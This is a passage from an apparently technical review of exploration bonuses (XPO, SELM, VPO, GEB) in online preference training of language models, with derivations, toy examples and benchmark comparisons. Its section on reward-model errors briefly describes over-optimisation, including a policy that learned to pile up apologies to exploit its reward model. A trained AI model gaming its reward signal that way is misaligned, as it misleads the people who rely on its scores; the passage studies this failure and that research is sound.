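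Early labels can easily push the policy toward the worse answer. Even if the uncommon answer's reward is higher by 1, the common answer wins 27% of their comparisons. If the early labels favor the common answer, the bonus would add to the error until later labels corrected it. Those labels would arrive more slowly because the policy would write the uncommon answer less often.

Li and colleagues use a different test of optimism, which XPO's term passes. They ask whether the derivative of the bonus with respect to a response's probability is higher for responses that earlier policies seldom produced, using the base model as a stand-in for those policies. For XPO the derivative is −π_ref/π, which is higher where π_ref is small if π is held fixed. But at the start of training, when π equals π_ref, the derivative is −1 for every answer. Because the probabilities must add up to one, equal derivatives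 leave them unchanged. Passing the test therefore doesn't guarantee that training will move toward rare answers.

The average push also depends on which policy generated the samples. If they come from another policy π_s, the push becomes κ(π_j − π_s,j). In round two of the Llama-3-8B experiment, Xie and colleagues used the current policy's own samples, so the term amplified movement away from the policy that began the round, regardless of how that policy differed from the base model.

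### Where the exact minimum lies

The exact minimum that XPO's guarantee assumes can be very different from the policy that gradient descent reaches.

To see this, merge the uncommon and nonsensical answers into a single rare answer with base probability 0.1, and let q be the probability the policy gives it. Suppose no label compares it with the common answer. The DPO loss is then the same for every q, and the bonus alone decides. Averaged over base responses and divided by κ, it is

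b(q) = 0.9 log(1 − q) + 0.1 log q.

This example uses the earlier limit on likelihoods, a factor of about 22,000, with β = 0.1 and V_max = 1. The function b peaks at −0.33 when q = 0.1, where the policy equals the base model. It falls to −1.2 when the rare answer is as unlikely as the limit allows, and to −9.1 when the common answer is that unlikely. The exact minimum therefore puts nearly all the probability on the rare answer, which is the optimism the theorem relies on. Gradient descent, however, only moves downhill from its current point. If earlier labels have left q at 0.05, it moves toward the endpoint where b is −1.2 and suppresses the rare answer.

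Early in training, the base model's samples may not include the rare answer. The bonus then consists only of log(1 − q) terms, and gradient descent moves slowly toward the rare answer. Each step raises the rare answer's logit by κq and lowers the common one's by the same amount. Reaching even odds takes about 5/κ steps from q = 0.1 and about 500/κ steps from q = 0.001. The number of steps is roughly inversely proportional to the answer's probability, as is the number of draws needed to sample it. A gradient step costs less than a label, but the exact minimiser would move to the rare answer in a single round.

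Real training stops long before such a minimum. Each round of the Llama experiment made two passes over about 20,000 pairs in batches of 16, or roughly 2,500 updates, with a very small κ. These figures don't show how far the bonus moved the model, because a step in a neural network is not comparable with a step in this example, but they make it unlikely that each round ended at a global minimum. Xie and colleagues leave the analysis of the optimisation landscape to future work.

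The exact minimum is also less selective than the gradient. If the uncommon and nonsensical answers are separated again, with the same limit on likelihoods, the average of log π over base responses is −9.1 when nearly all the probability goes to the uncommon answer and −10.3 when it goes to the nonsensical one. The nonsensical answer gives the lower average because the policy can then reduce the probability of both answers that the base model usually writes.

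A tighter limit can reverse this. Suppose the implied rewards of any two answers may differ by at most 1. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives the uncommon answer a probability of 0.99 and the nonsensical one 0.01. When β is below about 0.02, the nonsensical answer gets the most probability again, because the penalty for moving to such an unlikely answer shrinks with β. Later labels would normally correct this, but at small β, where XPO is supposed to help most, exact optimism can involve trying nonsensical answers first.

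Newer work suggests that the gap between an objective's optimum and the result of gradient steps is a general problem. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study REINFORCE, a basic method that follows the gradient of expected reward. Their example has one prompt, a separate logit for each answer, exact gradients, and a base model that gives the best answer a probability of at least one in six. Yet that answer's probability can fall almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising, and recovering it can take exponentially many steps. A KL penalty to the base model doesn't prevent this, because it has to be weak for the policy to improve much, and in their example it pulls back strongly only after the best answer has lost most of its probability.

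Huang and colleagues show that repeatedly replacing the reference model with the latest policy avoids the problem, because each stage can then use a stronger penalty. Their result doesn't cover XPO, which has a different loss, but it does show that gradient steps can fail even when the objective has a good optimum, every answer has its own logit and the starting model is good.

### What keeps the explored answers plausible

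In the gradient calculation, plausibility comes from the current policy, which inherits most of its probabilities from the base model. In the exact minimum, it comes from the KL anchor, which heavily penalizes shifting probability to very unlikely answers. Novelty comes from lowering the probability of what the base model usually writes, but under gradient descent the labels largely determine which alternative gains probability.

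An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability more evenly. Starting from (0.90, 0.099, 0.001), its first step raises the uncommon answer's logit about 30 times as much as the nonsensical one's. For XPO's bonus after a common response, the ratio is 99. If the entropy bonus were the only training signal, it would eventually give each answer a probability of one third. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that maximising entropy can promote completely implausible tokens merely because they are unlikely. XPO's gradient is less prone to this because it raises the logits of very unlikely answers so little, but this also makes it slow to find a good answer that has a very low probability under the policy.

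### Shared parameters

The largest simplification in the three-answer case is that each response has its own logit. In a language model, all responses depend on the same parameters, so lowering the likelihood of one also changes the likelihood of others. According to Ren, the size of this effect depends on how similar the responses are, how confident the model is in them, and how severe the squeezing is.

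Sensible answers to a prompt probably resemble one another more than they resemble gibberish, so suppose that half of every change to the common answer's logit also applies to the uncommon answer's, and vice versa. A common response from the base model then raises the uncommon answer's log-likelihood by 0.090κ instead of 0.179κ. If the whole change carries over, the two sensible answers' logits change by the same amount, and only the nonsensical answer gains log-likelihood, by 0.002κ. Shared updates can also help a good but rare approach spread from one prompt to others.

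Shared parameters also affect how the DPO part of the loss behaves. In the three-answer case, a preference pair moves only the logits of its two answers, so it causes no squeezing by itself. In a language model, two responses usually diverge after a few tokens, and their gradients no longer cancel from there on. Ren tested this with a small model that predicts each token from the previous one, using a vocabulary of 16 tokens. Training it on equally strong positive and negative examples made its distributions more peaked, whereas training on positive examples alone made them flatter.

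Ren uses this to explain the common observation that the likelihoods of preferred and rejected responses can both fall during DPO training. XPO adds another downward push, on preferred responses as well. In their own method, Li and colleagues compute the bonus only on rejected responses, so an uncommon answer that wins its comparison does not get the large downward push shown in the first table.

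## Optimistic reward estimates: SELM and VPO

Two papers from about the same time as XPO reached nearly the same bonus by starting from the reward function. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SELM, and Cen and colleagues introduced Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization (VPO). When several reward functions fit the labels about equally well, both methods, like XPO, favour one under which some policy could score very well.

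### From two levels of optimisation to one

Ordinary reward fitting looks for the function r with the lowest loss L(r) on the preference pairs. In its simplest form, SELM looks instead for the r that maximises

−L(r) + α · max_y r(x,y),

where α is the weight on optimism. The larger α is, the worse a fit the learner accepts in exchange for a higher peak.

Nobody can search all possible responses for the best one, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the best policy under the usual KL penalty. They also subtract the average reward of the reference model's responses:

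maximise over r: −L(r) + α · max_π { E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }.

This problem has two levels, because evaluating each candidate r means finding the best policy for it. The closed-form solution of the KL-regularised objective reduces it to one level:

1. For a given r, the best policy is π_r ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β), and E_π[r] − β · KL then equals β log Z(x). The expression in braces becomes β log Z(x) − E_ref[r].
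2. Rearranging the formula for π_r gives r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Averaged over the reference model's responses, this is E_ref[r] = β · E_ref[log π_r − log π_ref] + β log Z(x).
3. On subtraction the two β log Z(x) terms cancel, which leaves −β · E_ref[log π_r − log π_ref].
4. Written in terms of the policy, L(r) is the DPO loss. The likelihoods under π_ref don't depend on the policy being trained, so they drop out.

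The result is to minimise

L_DPO(π) + αβ · E_ref[log π(ỹ|x)],

which is XPO's loss with κ = αβ. The expression left at step 3 is also β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r). A reward function therefore counts as optimistic exactly to the extent that its best policy abandons what the reference model usually writes.

### The shift ambiguity

VPO also estimates rewards optimistically. It fits r by minimising L(r) − α · J*(r), where J*(r) is the highest value of the KL-regularised objective that any policy can reach if r is the true reward.

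Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, rewards of 101 and 100 for two answers fit the labels as well as rewards of 1 and 0. But J* is 100 higher for the first pair. A learner trained to favor high J* could therefore improve its score without limit by adding a constant to every reward, while learning nothing about which answer is better. Li and colleagues prove that both the constant and the bonus disappear in a DPO-style loss.

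Cen and colleagues remove the ambiguity by choosing a fixed distribution over responses, which they call the calibration distribution π_cal, and considering only reward functions whose average under it is zero. Any reward function can be shifted to meet this condition, so the condition doesn't rule out any pattern of preferences.

Calibration also makes J* easy to compute. As in XPO's proof, r − β log(π_r/π_ref) is the same for every response, so J* is its average under any distribution. Averaging over π_cal removes r, which has mean zero there, and gives

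J*(r) = −β · E_cal[log π_r − log π_ref] = β · KL(π_cal ‖ π_r) − β · KL(π_cal ‖ π_ref).

The last term is a constant, so raising J* means moving the policy away from π_cal, whatever π_cal is. When π_cal = π_ref, the bonus is the same as XPO's.

The choice of π_cal determines which answers the bonus favours. Suppose the base model gives a common answer probability 0.9 and an uncommon one 0.1, with β = 0.1, and no preference label compares them. Reward function A gives 1 to the uncommon answer and 0 to the common one, and reward function B does the reverse. If π_cal is the base model, J* is 0.67 for A and 0.09 for B, so optimism favours the uncommon answer. If π_cal instead gives the uncommon answer probability 0.9, J* is −0.13 for A and 0.89 for B, so optimism favours the common answer. Calibration makes the bonus well defined, but the bonus encourages exploration only if π_cal resembles past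 samples.

SELM has no separate calibration step. Subtracting E_ref[r] has the same effect, because a constant added to every reward raises E_π[r] and E_ref[r] equally and cancels in the difference.

### SELM's moving reference model

In practice, Zhang and colleagues replace π_ref with the newly trained policy after every round, so the bonus pushes the policy away from its version at the end of the previous round instead of from the original base model. Each round also starts with the policy equal to the reference, where the bonus's average push is zero, so the first change in the policy must again come from the labels.

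Updating the reference model each round weakens the constraint that keeps responses plausible. If a response can become up to 100 times as likely as under the current reference in each round, then after three rounds it can be up to a million times as likely as under the original model. This helps the policy reach good answers that were initially very rare, but it can raise the probability of implausible ones just as much.

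Zhang and colleagues argue that SELM's bonus is more selective than DPO. They point out that DPO already lowers the average log-likelihood of the reference model's responses, which shifts probability indiscriminately to unseen text. To show that SELM is more selective, they write the gradient of the bonus as an average over the policy's responses, each weighted by exp(−r̂/β), where r̂ is the implied reward. The bonus therefore acts most strongly to lower the probability of responses with low implied reward.

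The algebra is right, but the weight exp(−r̂/β) is just π_ref/π. A low implied reward means the policy already gives the response less probability than the reference model did, for whatever reason. The bonus pushes such responses down further, the same amplification as in the three-answer example. According to a theorem in the paper, the bonus lowers the likelihood of responses from a policy that minimises implied reward under a KL penalty. The proof shows that this policy is always the reference model, so the theorem restates what the bonus does, and we can't learn from it which unseen responses gain.

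### VPO's regret guarantee

The guarantee for VPO bounds its regret over T rounds. Cen and colleagues assume that the true reward is linear in d known features of the prompt and response, with feature vectors of length at most 1 and coefficient vectors of length at most C. In each round the current policy writes both responses. With high probability, and for a suitable α,

regret ≤ Õ( exp(2C + C/β) · √(m·d·T) ),

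where m is the largest value of π_cal/π_ref, and Õ omits constants and logarithms. If π_cal is the base model, m is 1. The average shortfall per round falls as 1/√T, the standard rate for optimistic methods that compute explicit confidence bounds.

The proof is much like XPO's but uses linearity in place of coverability. Linearity limits the learner's surprises because new responses can differ from past ones in only d independent directions.

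The factor exp(2C + C/β) makes VPO's bound very weak at small β. With C = 1, it is about 20 at β = 1, 163,000 at β = 0.1 and 2 × 10⁴⁴ at β = 0.01. The theorem therefore doesn't show that optimism makes learning feasible at small β, where plain sampling has the most trouble. The C/β term arises because the labels compare two responses from the current policy, while calibration fixes rewards relative to π_cal. If the policy has almost stopped writing the responses that π_cal favours, comparisons between its own responses provide little information about them. XPO avoids this factor by taking the second response from the base model.

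The theorem for SELM uses a proof technique that its authors credit to Xie and colleagues, and it covers a version of the algorithm closer to XPO. Its bound contains a factor of exp(R), where R is the largest allowed value of |log(π/π_ref)|. If a response may become 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model, that factor is 22,000, so this bound also has the problem at small β.

### Tests on small synthetic problems

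Cen and colleagues first tested VPO on two problems where they could compute regret exactly: one with ten answers and random rewards between 0 and 1, and one with 50 answers and rewards linear in ten features. They collected five comparisons per round and averaged the results over 50 runs. With a well-chosen α, VPO had slightly higher regret than plain reward fitting in the first 100 rounds and lower regret in the long run, as one would expect if exploration lowers reward at first.

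These problems contain no rare good answers, though. In the ten-answer problem, the base model's logits lie between 0 and 1, so every answer has a probability of at least 3.9%. With β = 1, the optimal policy can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most 2.7. The test shows that optimism can help a learner sort out noisy comparisons among answers it samples regularly. It does not test whether optimism helps the learner find an answer it hardly ever writes.

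### Tests on language models

Zhang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-SFT, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained with RLHF. They first gave the Zephyr model one round of ordinary DPO. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 61,000 preference pairs with responses from various language models. For each prompt, the current policy generated one new response. PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter ranking model, ranked it against the two responses in the dataset, and the best and worst of the three formed the training pair.

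The baseline was iterative DPO with the same steps and no bonus. Zhang and colleagues tuned its batch size, learning rate and number of rounds, then kept those settings for SELM and searched only over the bonus weight. This makes the comparison fairer than many. The VPO paper later tested its method on Zephyr in a similar set-up and took the DPO figures from the SELM paper.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after each round, and the final score on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a judge model marks out of 10.

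| Model and method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MT-Bench, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, iterative DPO | 20.53 | 22.12 | 22.19 | 7.46 |
| Zephyr, SELM | 20.52 | 21.84 | 24.25 | 7.61 |
| Zephyr, VPO | 22.53 | 21.84 | 22.15 | 7.61 |
| Llama-3, iterative DPO | 30.89 | 33.91 | 33.17 | 8.18 |
| Llama-3, SELM | 31.09 | 33.53 | 34.67 | 8.25 |

SELM's main result is a win-rate gain of 16.2 points over Zephyr-7B-SFT and 11.8 over Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Iterative DPO without the bonus gained 14.2 and 10.3 points, so the bonus accounts for about an eighth of each gain. SELM leads DPO only in the third round, by 2.1 points on Zephyr and 1.5 on Llama-3, and the Llama-3 lead shrinks to 0.8 if DPO stops after its second round, which scored higher than its third. These leads are smaller than the 3 to 4 points that Xie and colleagues say such win rates can vary with the random seed.

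VPO's results strengthen that doubt. After three rounds, VPO is level with iterative DPO on AlpacaEval, and its best score, 22.53, comes from the first round. SELM and VPO use almost the same bonus on the same starting model, yet they finish 2.1 points apart, which is also the gap between SELM and DPO. (Both papers report the same second-round score, 21.84, and the same uncorrected win rate, 18.78, which might be a copying error.) Both methods do finish 0.15 ahead of DPO on MT-Bench.

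SELM and iterative DPO differ little on academic benchmarks. Across six of them, including grade-school mathematics and science questions, the final SELM model averages 58.9 with Zephyr as the base model and 65.0 with Llama-3, compared with 58.4 and 64.8 for iterative DPO.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the bonus weight on Zephyr. At 0.0001, SELM behaved much like iterative DPO, and large values made it less effective. They chose 0.001 for Zephyr but 0.0001 for Llama-3. The right scale may differ between models, but if the Zephyr result carries over, the bonus probably had little effect in the Llama-3 run.

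In one measurement, taken after the first round on Zephyr, SELM assigned higher implied rewards than DPO to both the preferred and the rejected held-out responses from UltraFeedback. The bonus had apparently moved probability from the model's own usual responses toward text written by other models.

The bonus adds almost no computation, according to Zhang and colleagues, because it needs only the likelihood of a response that the model has already generated. The set-up also makes exploration less necessary than usual, because every prompt comes with two responses from other models, which can include a good answer that the learner would never have sampled itself.

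Cen and colleagues ran a more direct test on TL;DR, a summarisation task. A small PaLM 2 model wrote the summaries and a larger one labelled them during training. They computed the bonus on a buffer of previously labelled responses, so it discouraged what the policy had already tried. This matches the intuition behind exploration well, although the theorem assumes a fixed π_cal. With the bonus, the win rate against the starting model fluctuated more during training, especially with the larger weight. VPO later overtook online DPO, and in direct comparisons it did better with a weight of 0.1 than with 0.01. This is better evidence for the bonus than the AlpacaEval results because performance increased with the weight, but it comes from a single task.

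### Optimism with new labels, pessimism without them

VPO handles fixed datasets by changing one sign. It then minimises L(r) + α · J*(r), which favours reward functions under which even the best policy does poorly. In terms of the policy, the loss becomes

L_DPO(π) − αβ · E_cal[log π(y|x)],

so training raises the likelihood of responses from π_cal instead of lowering it. Cen and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the one that performs best under the least favourable reward function, where a penalty keeps that function close to the labels. With linear rewards, its shortfall falls as 1/√N for N labelled pairs, provided that the data cover the responses a good policy would write.

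The sign changes because optimism relies on new labels to correct overestimates. A fixed dataset provides no new labels, so if the policy overrates an unfamiliar response, the error remains.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give a formula for the same contrast. If the learner's belief about a response's reward is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², an optimistic learner should train on an effective reward of μ + σ²/(2β), and a pessimistic one on μ − σ²/(2β). Take an unfamiliar response with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, and a well-tested one with a known reward of 0.6. At β = 0.1, the unfamiliar response counts as 0.7 under optimism and 0.3 under pessimism, so the sign of the adjustment determines which response has the higher effective reward. At β = 0.01, the adjustment grows to 2, far more than the 0.1 difference in estimated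 reward. SELM and VPO don't compute σ, but they make the same choice between optimism and pessimism for the reward function as a whole.

Cen and colleagues tested the pessimistic version on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They paired each training question's correct answer with each of three wrong ones, and trained two Llama 2 chat models and Flan-T5-XL. DPO's accuracy fell sharply after about 1,000 training steps, while VPO's held steady and ended higher on all three models. Pessimism may not be the only cause of such a gain. VPO allows π_cal to be the distribution of preferred responses, in which case the extra term is ordinary supervised training on good answers.

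### Exploration and errors in the reward model

The same reasoning leads to the main worry about exploration guided by a reward model. A reward model is reliable on responses like those in its training data. A bonus for unfamiliar responses steers the policy toward those the model is most likely to score incorrectly, so a high score for one of them may be an error.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how training against a fixed reward model usually keeps raising the model's score, while quality as people would judge it rises for a while and then often falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. In a simple case reported in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy produced more and more apologies until training collapsed.

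Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect without training the policy. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote N answers to each problem, and a fixed reward model picked one. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at N = 512, because a larger pool contains more odd answers that the reward model overrates. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

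Yu and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and used its prediction error on a new response to measure unfamiliarity. They subtracted this error from the reward as a penalty, whereas researchers in other areas of reinforcement learning add it to encourage exploration. With the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. The penalty helped less on BIG-Bench Hard, where accuracy fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. When a reward model is fixed, unfamiliarity is therefore a useful warning sign, and a bonus for it would favour the wrong responses.

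Defenders of exploration reply that online methods don't keep the reward estimate fixed. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give theoretical support for this reply in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly has to be inaccurate somewhere, and training makes it accurate where the data are. If all the data come from the starting model, the reward model can be misleading about the trained policy's responses, even with unlimited data. One remedy is to label new responses. Another, which needs no new labels, is to give more weight to old pairs that the current policy is likely to write, but this can't help with a kind of response that no pair contains.

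Repeated labelling reduced over-optimisation in experiments by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), reported in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds in which a small policy wrote responses to 1,000 instructions, a much larger reward model labelled them in place of humans, and a new small reward model was trained on the labels. After one round, the large model gave negative scores to policies that had moved far from the starting model. After four rounds, policies at the same distance still had positive scores. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

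Fresh labels therefore largely resolve the concern, but three features of SELM and VPO weaken this solution. The first is that the labels in the Zephyr and Llama-3 runs come from PairRM, which is itself a fixed model. New labels can correct the policy's implied reward where it differs from PairRM's scores, but if PairRM overrates some kind of response, exploring that kind only produces more labels that favour it. AlpacaEval uses a different judge and could reveal such errors. Zhang and colleagues also report that a larger bonus weight shifts responses toward higher PairRM scores, but this result could not reveal them because it relies on PairRM itself.

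SELM's algorithm applies the bonus in every round, including the last, after which no more labels arrive. Under VPO's reasoning, the last round is a fixed-data problem that calls for pessimism, or at least no optimism. Xie and colleagues, in contrast, set XPO's bonus to zero in their final round.

Finally, a policy may not recover from an error even after the reward estimate is corrected. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the original model in each round was most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round often stayed over-optimised, partly because their responses had become less varied. SELM uses its latest policy as the new reference model. Huang and colleagues found that replacing the reference in this way helps when gradients are exact and the reward is known. With a learned reward, however, there is the added risk that the policy won't recover from earlier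 errors.

Asghari and colleagues avoid much of the problem by separating exploration from policy training. Their system uses uncertainty only to decide which of sixteen sampled responses to send to the oracle, and it updates the reward model after every 64 labels. An uncertain response can therefore get a label without first being made more probable, but the policy must already be able to sample it. They also tried updating the policy without a separate reward model, as SELM and VPO do. The best version of this improved somewhat on offline RLHF but fell well short of their online system, though they don't report testing the SELM or VPO bonus.

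## When the bonus cancels out: the General Exploratory Bonus

SELM and VPO each need a way to stop a constant shift in the rewards from counting as optimism. Li and colleagues found that without one, the bonus has no effect on training under the usual KL penalty, and under several other penalties it favours responses the base model already writes often. They propose a replacement, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), and compare it with SELM, XPO and VPO in a common set-up. The paper appeared in October 2025, and they presented it at ICLR in 2026.

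### The optimism condition

An exploration bonus should push harder on responses that the learner has seldom seen. Li and colleagues turn this into a condition on derivatives:

∂/∂π_s(y|x) [ ∂L_bonus/∂π(y|x) ] < 0.

Training aims to increase L_bonus. The inner derivative is how much L_bonus grows when the policy gives response y slightly more probability, so it measures how strongly training pushes y's probability up. The sampling policy π_s is the combination of all policies that have produced data so far. The condition therefore requires the push on a response to weaken as that response becomes more common in the data. Nobody can compute π_s for a language model, so the base model is used instead.

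XPO's term passes this test, as the three-answer example showed, although at the start of training it pushes equally on every answer.

### Why the uncalibrated bonus cancels

In its simplest form, the two-level objective fits a reward function r by minimising L(r) − κ · max_π J(π, r), where L is the loss on the labels and J is the KL-regularised objective computed with r as the reward. Li and colleagues prove in their Lemma 3.1 that this produces the same policies as minimising L(r) alone. The proof takes four steps:

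1. Any reward function can be written as r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x), where π is the best policy for r and c(x) is a constant for each prompt.
2. As in the derivation of DPO, c(x) cancels when the labels compare two responses to the same prompt, so L(r) is the DPO loss of π.
3. The highest value of J is β log Σ π_ref exp(r/β). Substituting the expression for r gives β log(exp(c(x)/β) · Σ π), which is c(x), because the policy's probabilities add up to one.
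4. The whole objective is therefore L_DPO(π) minus κ times the average of c(x). The policy appears only in the first term and the constant only in the second, so the bonus has no influence on the choice of policy.

DPO has no c(x), so nothing remains of the bonus.

Suppose β = 0.1 and the base model gives two answers probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that swaps these probabilities has implied rewards of −0.22 and +0.22. Its average reward and its KL penalty are both 0.176, so J is zero. The base model has implied rewards of zero and no KL penalty, so its J is also zero. Maximizing J therefore does not favor either policy.

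### What happens under other penalties

The KL penalty is one of many ways to measure how far a policy has moved. The f-divergences form a large family:

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = E_ref[f(u)], with u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the usual penalty, also called reverse KL. Choosing f(u) = −log u gives forward KL, which grows quickly when the policy stops producing something the base model writes. The α-divergences are a subfamily that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1, with the Hellinger distance halfway between.

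A version of DPO called f-DPO handles these penalties by using βf′(u) as the implied reward. Li and colleagues substitute this into the two-level bonus and obtain β · E_ref[u f′(u) − f(u)]. Apart from constants, the results are:

| Penalty | Bonus that training increases |
|---|---|
| Reverse KL | a constant |
| Hellinger distance | E_ref[√(π/π_ref)] |
| Forward KL | E_ref[log(π/π_ref)] |

The average of π/π_ref over responses sampled from the base model is always 1. Since the square root and the logarithm are concave, the lower two expressions reach their maximum when the ratio is 1 for every response, that is, when the policy equals the base model. The forward-KL version is XPO's bonus with the sign reversed, so it raises the likelihood of the base model's samples.

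This result extends to f-divergences for which u f″(u) decreases, such as α-divergences with α below 1, but the effect reverses when u f″(u) increases. Li and colleagues claim the result for any f-divergence for which u f″(u) is monotone, and name the Pearson χ² divergence as an example. In their proof, they find the point where the derivative is zero, which is the base model, but do not check whether it is a maximum or a minimum. For χ², with f(u) = (u − 1)², the bonus is β · E_ref[u² − 1]. It is zero at the base model and positive everywhere else, so increasing it drives the policy away from the base model.

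### How far the criticism reaches

None of the three earlier methods trains on the objective in the lemma. SELM subtracts the average reward of base responses inside the inner maximisation, VPO allows only calibrated rewards, and XPO adds its likelihood term to the DPO loss. The cancellation therefore explains why some calibration is necessary, but it doesn't show that any of the three lacks a working bonus. Li and colleagues grant that the implemented methods have been effective, and they show that all three fit their repaired family. Their broader claim that existing bonuses fail applies to the uncalibrated formulation.

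They also object that VPO in practice replaces its calibration distribution with rejected responses, whose average reward may not be zero. This is a minor problem, because adding a constant to the reward can make its average zero under any fixed distribution. But the rejected responses change from round to round, which is a more serious departure from VPO's theory.

Their last objection is that these repairs work only for the KL penalty. This is true of the convenient formula with log π, but calibration also works for other f-divergences. Suppose the rewards average zero over the base model's responses. A policy that stays at the base model then has an average reward of zero and no penalty, so its value is zero under any f-divergence. The best policy's value is at least zero, and it is positive unless the base model is already optimal. Raising the best attainable value therefore favours reward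 functions under which a policy gains by moving away from the base model. For forward KL, the calibrated bonus is β · E_ref[log u + 1/u − 1], which is smallest at the base model instead of largest.

### The repaired family

GEB keeps the expression β · E_ref[u f′(u) − f(u)] but no longer requires u to be π/π_ref. Instead, u can be any function of the two likelihoods that stays above α and satisfies a condition on its derivatives. If u depends only on π, it is enough that u falls as π rises.

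Under reverse KL, the expression reduces to β · E_ref[u]. With u = 2 − π, one of the choices Li and colleagues tested, the bonus is −E_ref[π] apart from constants, and its derivative with respect to a response's probability is −π_ref. The bonus therefore pushes down a response with base probability 0.9 nine times as strongly as one with base probability 0.1, whatever the current policy. XPO and SELM correspond to u = 1 − log π.

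The other two choices under reverse KL give bonuses of 1/π and arctanh(1 − π), again averaged over base responses. All three satisfy the optimism condition. The table shows what they do at the start of training in the earlier case, where the base model gives a common answer probability 0.90, an uncommon one 0.099 and a nonsensical one 0.001. Each entry is the average change in a logit for a small gradient step, in multiples of κ and ignoring the factor β. These values are calculated from the formulas and are not in the paper.

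| Bonus | Common | Uncommon | Nonsensical |
|---|---|---|---|
| −π | −0.072 | +0.071 | +0.001 |
| −log π (XPO, SELM) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| arctanh(1 − π) | −0.034 | +0.034 | +0.0004 |
| 1/π | +1.700 | −0.703 | −0.997 |

The first bonus improves on XPO because it moves probability toward the uncommon answer before any label arrives. The bonus 1/π moves probability away from rare answers on average. An answer gains probability as long as it isn't sampled, but 1/π rises so steeply for small probabilities that training pushes a rare answer down extremely hard whenever the base model writes it. Like XPO's term, 1/π satisfies the optimism condition without favouring rare answers at the start of training.

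Whole responses raise a further difficulty because their likelihoods are so small. At a log-likelihood of −100, π is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the bonus −π has almost no gradient, while 1/π is about 3 × 10⁴³. In one experiment, Li and colleagues used κ = 50 for −π and κ = 0.05 for 1/π. The second value makes sense only if the code first rescales the likelihood, perhaps by averaging over tokens, but the paper describes no such step. For very small π, arctanh(1 − π) is nearly −½ log π plus a constant, so without rescaling, this bonus is approximately XPO's at half the weight.

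The freedom to choose u also has a theoretical drawback. The argument for XPO and VPO was that the bonus selects reward functions with a high attainable value. In GEB, the reward inside the bonus isn't the one the learner fits to the labels, so that argument doesn't apply. Li and colleagues prove that GEB satisfies their condition, but they give no bound on regret or on the number of labels needed.

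### Why the bonus uses only rejected responses

In practice, Li and colleagues compute the bonus only on the rejected response of each pair. Including the preferred response would lower the likelihood of answers the oracle has just favoured, including the good but rare ones the bonus is meant to find.

They tested this restriction with every combination of the three choices of u and three penalties. It raised the win rate in all nine cases, by 0.07 to 2.58 points. Under the Hellinger penalty, it produced most of GEB's advantage over f-DPO. The three bonuses scored between 0.4 points below f-DPO and 0.7 points above it when computed on all responses, and 1.3 to 3.0 points above it when computed only on rejected responses.

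Li and colleagues argue that the restriction preserves optimism because the base model gives rejected responses little probability. If so, that would be a reason against the restriction, because the bonus lowers the likelihood of any response it is computed on. A better justification is that the labels now help determine which responses become less likely. The bonus then combines exploration with a stronger penalty on rejected responses, so a gain in win rate may come from either.

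### SELM, XPO, VPO and GEB in one set-up

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues ran three rounds of training on Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 and on a Llama-3-8B model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the preference oracle. To test the trained models, they sampled 64 responses to each held-out prompt and measured how often each model beat its base model. They later repeated the DPO and GEB runs five times. The table gives win rates in per cent under the usual KL penalty, with standard deviations for the repeated runs.

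| Method | Mistral | Llama-3 | Mistral, five runs | Llama-3, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42 | 73.11 | 77.49 ± 1.32 | 72.89 ± 0.86 |
| SELM | 77.56 | 74.19 | – | – |
| XPO | 79.71 | 72.40 | – | – |
| VPO | 78.57 | 71.61 | – | – |
| GEB, −π | 81.00 | 74.34 | 80.60 ± 0.96 | 73.90 ± 1.10 |
| GEB, 1/π | 80.00 | 74.76 | 79.69 ± 1.10 | 74.36 ± 0.92 |
| GEB, arctanh(1 − π) | 79.71 | 74.98 | 79.60 ± 1.01 | 74.55 ± 1.02 |

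Because the runs were repeated, the comparison with DPO is more reliable than those for the earlier bonuses, which were based on single runs. On average, GEB leads by 2.1 to 3.1 points on Mistral and by 1.0 to 1.7 on Llama-3. Across both models and all three penalties, 13 of the 18 comparisons with f-DPO have a p-value below 0.05, without correction for multiple comparisons.

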